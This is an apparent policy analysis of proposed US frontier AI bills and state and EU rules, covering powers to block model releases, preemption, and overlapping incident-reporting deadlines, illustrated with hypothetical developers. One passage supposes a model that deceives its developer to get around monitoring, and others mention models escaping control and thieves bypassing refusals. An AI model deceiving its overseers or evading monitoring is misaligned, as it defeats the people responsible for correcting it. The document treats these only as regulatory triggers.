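In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would regulate both AI developers and their models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

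A duty of care can cover careless conduct that legislators didn't think to list. But courts usually apply such duties after something has gone wrong, so preventing harm would depend mostly on the power to block. The negotiators hadn't settled how strong that power would be, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

The senators were close to proposing a bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put the deal on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill*. Anthropic wanted developers to disclose risks publicly, and it opposed giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to issue injunctions. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by September 29 and that the senators might not introduce a bill before the November election.

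Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own draft in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16. Under this draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Commerce would have to make its case to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Under the Senate draft, by contrast, the company would have to sue to undo a decision officials had already made.

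Safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it would be under the FRONTIER Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). They also disliked the rules for outside evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department but wouldn't need a license. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price.

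Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws, which it called "not precise enough". That promise doesn't address the complaint about blocking models. In June the company had published a policy plan that would give the government authority to block dangerous deployments, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). The October draft kept that authority but made it slow to use.

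### A careless company and a careful one

Suppose two very large rival developers, Alder and Birch, both plan to release their newest models next week. Alder has weak security. Its engineers can copy model weights to their laptops, and nobody reads the access logs. But its new model passes every capability test because the testers find no dangerous ability. Birch protects its weights well, but its new model fails one test by giving novices substantial help in making a pathogen.

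| Proposal | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | Can release if it cooperates with the testing program | Can release if it cooperates with the testing program |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Can release, but may face fines and a critical verifier | Commerce can stop the release if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Senate draft | Can probably release, but may breach its duty of care | The government could block the release, and Birch could sue |
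| Anthropic's draft | Can release | Can release unless Commerce persuades a court |

The FRONTIER Act does the most about Alder. Alder would have to explain in its framework how it secures unpublished weights. If it didn't follow the framework, the Attorney General could seek fines of up to $1 million a day and a court order requiring it to comply. Commerce would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, but it's unclear from the text whether these could include a particular level of security.

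Even so, Alder might satisfy its verifier, which weighs a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, because a thief can't do catastrophic harm with a model that has no dangerous abilities. That assessment doesn't cover Alder's next model, which may be dangerous and will have the same weak security. It also doesn't cover Alder's training methods, because the framework's security requirement applies only to weights. No proposal in the table would let officials forbid Alder to train the next model until it had fixed its security, as a license for the firm could.

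Birch's case depends on the word "imminent", because a failed test isn't enough for an order under the FRONTIER Act. Birch could argue that its filters stop dangerous requests and that anyone making a pathogen would need months. The Secretary could reply that the danger begins on the day of release, and the bill's definition of "imminent" includes an "impending" risk. A sensible compromise would be an order that allowed release with the filters but barred Birch from publishing the weights.

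Birch has 10 days to challenge an order by requesting a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, leaving Commerce five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expires.

Under Anthropic's draft, the government has to wait before it can act. A court can still order Birch to withdraw its model a week after release if Birch only sells access to it, but a ruling that comes a day after Birch publishes the weights will achieve very little.

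### Three newer texts

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious frontier AI bills under discussion as of December 4, not including the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Senate draft or Anthropic's draft. One of the three is Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte has not formally joined, though Trahan says the two are still talking. The revision keeps a power to block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards, so Alder would still have little to fear.

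Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call this a licensing regime, but it is model approval, because the approval applies to the model rather than the company. The company would have to persuade officials to allow the release, and officials could refuse without showing that a catastrophe was imminent.

The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. The Commerce Department could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Evaluators who worked at Alder every day might well notice the weights on its engineers' laptops. The draft would also let officials limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. Most of it would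 take effect after 18 months, but the power to halt a model in an emergency would start almost immediately.

The SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. If it can enforce that deadline, developers will face one of the FRONTIER Act's main requirements before Congress votes on the bill.

### What happens to state laws

A federal law can preempt state laws, so that states can no longer enforce them. The Risk Evaluation Act has no preemption clause, so the California, New York and Illinois laws would continue alongside it. The other three proposals would have replaced at least part of those laws.

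The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June, which would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it harmful overall. The sponsors narrowed the preemption over seven weeks of feedback, according to a statement on Capitol Releases.

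The July text bars states from imposing new disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting obligations on AI developers where these concern catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the three state laws as the text's targets. States could still protect children, decide which models their own agencies buy, and regulate companies that deploy AI.

The ban on state rules has no delayed start, but large developers would have a year to publish a framework under the federal law. California could lose the power to enforce its framework requirement months before the federal one began. One supporter of the bill, quoted on Capitol Releases, asked Congress to leave state laws in place until their replacements were ready. The gap would be easy to close, and doing so would add little work for developers, who already have frameworks.

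The July text would also prevent a state from licensing developers or approving models to reduce catastrophic risk, because its auditing section covers any approval a state requires before training or release. It is less clear whether California could still give itself an emergency power to halt a model, since such a power is not disclosure, auditing or incident reporting.

The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, though the senators have published no text showing how far. Anthropic's draft would override state rules in roughly the same areas as the FRONTIER Act, but not laws on child safety or civil rights. In June, the company had urged Congress not to block state laws before federal standards existed.

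By December the politics had changed, and none of the three newer texts would preempt stronger state laws. The three existing state laws are nearly identical, so for now there is little conflict to remove, although uniform rules do save companies money and fifty conflicting definitions of a frontier model would help nobody. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), offers a good compromise. A company that met the federal standard would satisfy any state rule that was no stricter, and states could still set stricter ones.

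### Who should be able to stop a release

Only the power to block a release can keep a dangerous model from the public, since fines come after a disaster. This power is most valuable for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released. It also makes tests more useful, since a company has more reason to fix a problem if officials can block the release than if they can only write a report.

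Opponents fear that officials will use the power to reward friends and punish critics. They have some evidence, since a federal judge found in August that one of the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic was unlawful retaliation. The FRONTIER Act gives the final decision to the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee who must consult the department's head of AI security but can ignore the advice. A mistaken order made in good faith could also do harm, for example by keeping a useful model from people who defend hospitals against hackers.

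Even if Congress rejected the bills, the government could still restrict models. In June it used export law to take two models off the market, with no hearing or appeal. A statute could make such actions less arbitrary. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to give written reasons, tell Congress within three days and prove the case at a hearing. The Act would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

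Officials could get around this last protection by giving another reason. Commerce based its June letter partly on the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models, and it could argue that this is a different ground. The exclusivity clause might also cover informal pressure, but a company would have to sue its regulator to find out.

Court review under the FRONTIER Act also comes too late. Except on constitutional grounds, a company can't challenge a provisional order in court until a final order replaces it. That could take 45 days, while the June license requirement lasted only 18 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 64 days after a closed model of similar ability, so a company under a wrongful order could lose most of its lead over open competitors before a judge reviewed the evidence.

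ARI proposes a better balance. A senior official named in the statute could halt a model at once, for example by stopping Birch from publishing its weights, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would stay in force for a fixed period while the court considered the request, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to extend it. This would work less well if the evidence was classified or the judge had no technical help, so the law should address both problems.

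## One release and one incident under several sets of rules

A developer that sells one model in several places has to satisfy the government of each. The duties in California's and New York's acts add to those under other laws, so obeying one state's act doesn't excuse a company from obeying the other's. The burden depends on how the duties overlap, which is easiest to judge from a particular case.

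Suppose Alder has annual revenue above $500 million, has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. On March 1, 2027, it releases the model in California, New York and the EU. On April 7 its security team discovers that thieves have copied the weights. On April 18 Alder learns that the thieves used the stolen model to attack a hospital in Lyon, where a patient died after the computers failed.

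### The documents due at release

Alder told the European Commission on November 2, 2026, that the model would pass the EU's compute threshold. That notice started the first deadline in the table.

| Deadline | Document | Recipient | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 30, 2026 | Safety and Security Framework, in final form | AI Office, within five business days of the company's approval | EU Code |
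| January 1, 2027 | Disclosure statement about the company | New York's Department of Financial Services | New York |
| January 1, 2027, in New York and already in force in California | Safety framework | Alder's own website | Both states |
| March 1 | Transparency report on the model | Alder's own website | Both states |
| March 1, or March 22 if Alder sends an interim version first | Model Report | AI Office | EU Code |
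| Every three months | Summary of risks from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's Department of Financial Services | Both states |
| September 1 | Updated Model Report, if the model has changed and is still among Alder's most capable | AI Office | EU Code |

Alder must also provide the documents that Article 53 of the AI Act requires of every provider. New York opened its registration portal in November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

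### Deadlines after the theft

At first, only the EU requires a report. Under the Code, whose text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the theft of weights is a serious cybersecurity breach. Alder must report it within five days of learning that its model is involved.

In AGORA's copy of California's act and the New York State Senate's text, a theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Both states require a warning within 24 hours if a critical incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone isn't a critical incident, so Alder doesn't have to warn either state on April 7, even if it expects the thieves to attack hospitals.

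The patient's death brings in both states and starts new deadlines in the EU.

| Deadline | Report | Recipient | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 12 | Initial report on the theft | AI Office | EU, five days |
| April 19 | Warning, if the danger of death or serious injury is imminent | A suitable authority, such as the police | Both states, 24 hours |
| April 20 | Initial report, if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure | AI Office | EU, two days |
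| April 21 | Incident report | New York's Department of Financial Services | New York, 72 hours |
| April 23 | Initial report on the cyberattack | AI Office | EU, five days |
| April 28 | Initial report on the death | AI Office | EU, ten days |
| May 3 | Incident report | California's Office of Emergency Services | California, 15 days |
| May 10 | Update, if the theft is unresolved | AI Office | EU, every four weeks |
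| 60 days after the incident is resolved | Final report | AI Office | EU |

The Code also sets a 15-day deadline for reporting serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It would be sensible for Alder to send the AI Office one report on the hospital incident by the earliest deadline that applies. French authorities may need a copy too.

New York's 72 hours begin when Alder determines that a critical incident has occurred, or when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. California's 15 days begin when Alder discovers the incident. Alder's lawyers might want a week to decide whether the theft "resulted in" the death, since the hospital's outdated software may have contributed, but New York's 72 hours could run out before they decide.

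The states require only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The EU's initial report must also trace the chain of events and describe the harm and Alder's response. The final report adds a root cause analysis.

### The same information sent twice

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' frameworks and transparency reports as identical. Alder publishes these documents on its website, so one copy can serve both states if it is detailed enough for New York. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), the two laws also cover the same companies and models, apart from a few New York qualifiers such as an exemption for academic research.

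Alder has to send its internal-use summaries and incident reports to both states. This is a nuisance, but emailing the same file to a second office takes little effort.

The EU creates more work for Alder because its documents differ in form and detail from those the states require. Alder can remove trade secrets from what it publishes for the states, but the AI Office normally gets the full Model Report. The Code lets Alder refer to information it has already given the AI Office, but makes no similar allowance for reports it has sent to California.

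### Different standards for the same act

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, treats New York's 72-hour reporting deadline as a marked departure from California's 15 days. Alder can write one report for New York and send it to California the same day, 12 days early. Both states let a company correct its report later. The drawback is that engineers have to help write reports while they are still trying to contain the attack.

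Differences in what counts as an incident are harder to deal with. CSIS found that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any state law, but Alder still needs to check each incident against both the EU's list and the states'. Suppose a model deceives Alder to get around its monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and Alder stops it before it does any harm. Both states require a report, but the EU probably doesn't, because the Code's deadlines all depend on some actual harm or breach.

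In *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado warns that legal definitions of a frontier model may diverge further. She wants Congress to have the Commerce Department's testing center develop one definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. A single definition would simplify compliance, but if it failed to cover a dangerous model, so would every law that used it.

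### Three possible conflicts

With either kind of overlap, Alder can comply by doing extra work. A true conflict arises only when obeying one rule means breaking another.

Approving a fixed version of a model may conflict with requiring the developer to repair it at once. Suppose Alder discovers that the thieves' method of getting past the model's refusals also works on the version its customers use. Engineers can retrain the model within a day. Under the Code, if the repair materially changes how the model behaves, Alder must complete a full risk assessment and update its Model Report before releasing it. The extra 15 business days for sending the report don't extend the deadline for the assessment.

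Alder can still obey every rule by restricting or withdrawing the model until the assessment is complete. That may be the right choice for a chatbot, but it could be dangerous if hospitals use the model to defend their networks.

American drug law has dealt with a similar problem. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a drug company argued that it couldn't follow both its federally approved label and a state duty to give a stronger warning. The Supreme Court disagreed, because a federal rule let the company strengthen the warning before officials approved the change. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court found that makers of generic drugs couldn't follow both federal and state requirements, because their labels had to match the brand-name label.

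An approval law for AI could likewise let developers add filters or restrict access immediately and tell officials afterward. It should be stricter about retraining, which can have side effects that take more than a day to notice.

Secrecy orders are a more serious problem. Suppose the thieves don't yet know that anyone has noticed the theft, and American investigators obtain an order forbidding Alder to tell anyone outside the US government about it. Both states let Alder redact its published documents to protect national security or comply with federal law, but those clauses don't cover incident reports. A valid federal order would still override a conflicting state duty. California's act also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, while New York's has no such clause.

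No similar rule settles a conflict between the United States and the EU. The Code allows a company to redact its Model Report when required by national security laws that bind it, which can include American laws, but it allows redactions to incident reports only to comply with EU law. Alder would therefore have to send the AI Office a report by April 12 even though an American order forbade it. The Code permits later reports in exceptional circumstances, which might cover a delay of a week but probably not an indefinite one. The two governments could avoid the problem by agreeing in advance that investigators will inform the AI Office themselves, in confidence.

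The last candidate requires a hybrid regime with real power to refuse permission. Suppose officials suspend Alder's firm license after the theft, but an older Alder model that the accounting firm relies on still has a valid approval. Alder can obey the law by shutting the older model down, because the approval permits Alder to offer the model but doesn't require it to. The two permissions therefore don't conflict, though the shutdown could do serious harm by breaking Alder's contracts and leaving its customers without a tool they need.

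Legislators could reduce this disruption by allowing partial suspensions. Officials could then stop Alder from training and releasing new models while it keeps serving approved ones under supervision. That would be reasonable if the older model runs on separate, secure servers. If it runs in a data center the thieves can still access, officials should move it to another host or accept the interruption.

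### What the overlap costs

Public evidence on these costs is scarce. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that even the strictest rules then under discussion would cost between 0.07 and 1.34 percent of the total investment in a model. At the higher rate, compliance would cost Alder $13.4 million on a $1 billion model. The estimate covers models trained with 10^24 to 10^26 operations and predates the final AI Act and the Code. The Future Society also used it to argue for stricter rules.

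The American Enterprise Institute's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* suggests that official estimates of compliance costs can be far too low. Its author had ChatGPT, Claude and Grok act as compliance officers and estimate how many hours a company would need to follow new California privacy rules and a proposed federal AI reporting rule. Their cost estimates were consistently much higher than the government's. This is a reason to distrust the official numbers, but a chatbot's guess is poor evidence of what a company would spend. Neither rule is one of the frontier laws, and the institute usually favors light regulation.

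Much of the other evidence comes from people who work with the industry or share its concerns. Law firms such as Morrison Foerster and Wiley advise companies on complying with the laws they compare. Their comparisons are useful for finding differences between the laws but don't estimate what those differences cost. Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, which opposes prior approval, calls overly broad definitions a "compliance tax" but gives no cost figures.

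None of these sources measures the cost of duplication, meaning the added cost of complying with all the regimes rather than only the most demanding one. For Alder, that cost is probably small at release. The state laws require roughly what large developers already do, while CSET says the EU Code's safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. Most of the extra work would therefore remain if California and New York repealed their laws.

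There is even less evidence about real conflicts. Published comparisons mostly describe differences in scope, thresholds and timing, which a company can usually handle by meeting the stricter rule. But New York's act isn't in force yet and the Commission's enforcement powers are only months old, so conflicts have had little time to arise. Companies may also not disclose a conflict that involves a secrecy order.

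### Accepting another government's report

California already has a way to avoid some duplication. Its Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting rules are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer that declares its intent to follow the designated federal standard satisfies California's reporting duty by meeting that standard, and violates California's law if it fails to. A voluntary federal guideline could therefore become binding on companies that choose this route.

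The drawback is that California might never receive the report, because the federal standard doesn't have to require one to the state. New York has a similar clause but makes the company send the state a copy at the same time. New York's design is better, since sending a copy takes almost no effort and lets state officials spot a problem that federal officials overlook. Illinois also has an interoperability clause, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

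These clauses would do little for Alder in April 2027 unless a suitable federal standard exists by then. In California and New York, they cover only incident reports, and Alder's report to the EU doesn't qualify because the EU isn't a federal authority.

Mutual recognition would go further, with each government accepting the other's filings. California and New York could easily do this for their nearly identical documents. California could also accept the EU's report on the hospital attack without losing much information. But the EU couldn't safely rely on California's rules to find out about thefts, since it would learn of a theft only after somebody got hurt. If governments recognized each other's rules without checking that they were equally strict, companies would file wherever the rules were weakest.

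A common form would make recognition easier. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* reports that the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents is meant to align with an international reporting framework from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But the draft covers only high-risk AI systems, not the separate duty on general-purpose models like Alder's.

### One report or one regulator

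Governments can also keep their own rules and share the information. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. New York's act lets its office pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies. California's act lets officials send incident reports to the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but doesn't clearly mention other states. Reports might therefore flow more easily from New York to California than the other way.

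Under a fuller version of this plan, Alder would file one report by the earliest deadline, and each government would receive only the parts it needs. The main danger is a security breach, because a shared database of developers' weaknesses would be a very attractive target. The common file should therefore leave out instructions for repeating an attack.

A lead regulator would save more work. New York's Department of Financial Services, for example, could receive the reports, question Alder and coordinate with the other states. The EU already has something close to this in the AI Office, which acts for the whole Union. Alder would deal with one set of officials during an emergency, and those officials could develop expertise. But if the lead regulator was slow or too friendly with the company, the other regulators might wait for it instead of acting, so they should keep the power to act alone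 in an emergency.

### A shorter review for licensed companies

In a hybrid regime, licensing Alder as a company could shorten the review of each of its models. Suppose a full review takes 60 days, of which 40 go to checking the company's security, staff vetting and testing methods. If inspectors have recently examined these for Alder's license, the model's reviewers could skip most of that work and finish in about 20 days.

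In a pilot program that began in 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration explored whether it could assess a medical software developer's quality and safety practices first and then review that developer's products more quickly. The agency concluded in 2022 that the approach would need new legislation. Legislators who want a shorter review for AI should therefore write it into the law from the start.

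A company's good record shouldn't shorten the tests of what its new model can do, because its conduct with earlier models is weak evidence about a new ability. The Code more sensibly lets developers reuse the parts of an earlier risk assessment that are still appropriate for the model.

Alder was in good standing when it released its model on March 1, so officials would have relied on the security inspection behind its license. If that inspection missed the flaw later used in the April theft, the same mistake would affect every model that officials had approved through the shorter review. Alder should then lose access to the shorter review, and officials should quickly recheck the security conditions on all of those approvals.

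Shorter review could also favor established companies, since a newcomer has no record. The authority could let a new company request an inspection before training its first model, so that it can qualify based on its current practices.

### When a second check is useful

Removing duplication can go too far, because one regulator may catch what another misses. In Alder's case, the AI Office learns of the theft by April 12, six days before the patient's death triggers the state laws. If all three governments had used the states' definition, none would have required a report before someone died.

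A second review helps most when it uses different evidence. Suppose two regulators each have a 30 percent chance of missing a serious flaw. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 9 percent of the time. But if both only read Alder's report, and Alder left the flaw out, the second reading adds almost nothing. An inspector who reads server logs and a tester who attacks the model are much less likely to miss the same flaw.

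Governments should therefore combine forms and share reports, but keep inspections and tests separate where a mistake would be hard to undo. For example, if Alder wanted to publish its model's weights, it would be worth waiting a few weeks for a second team to try to remove the model's safeguards.
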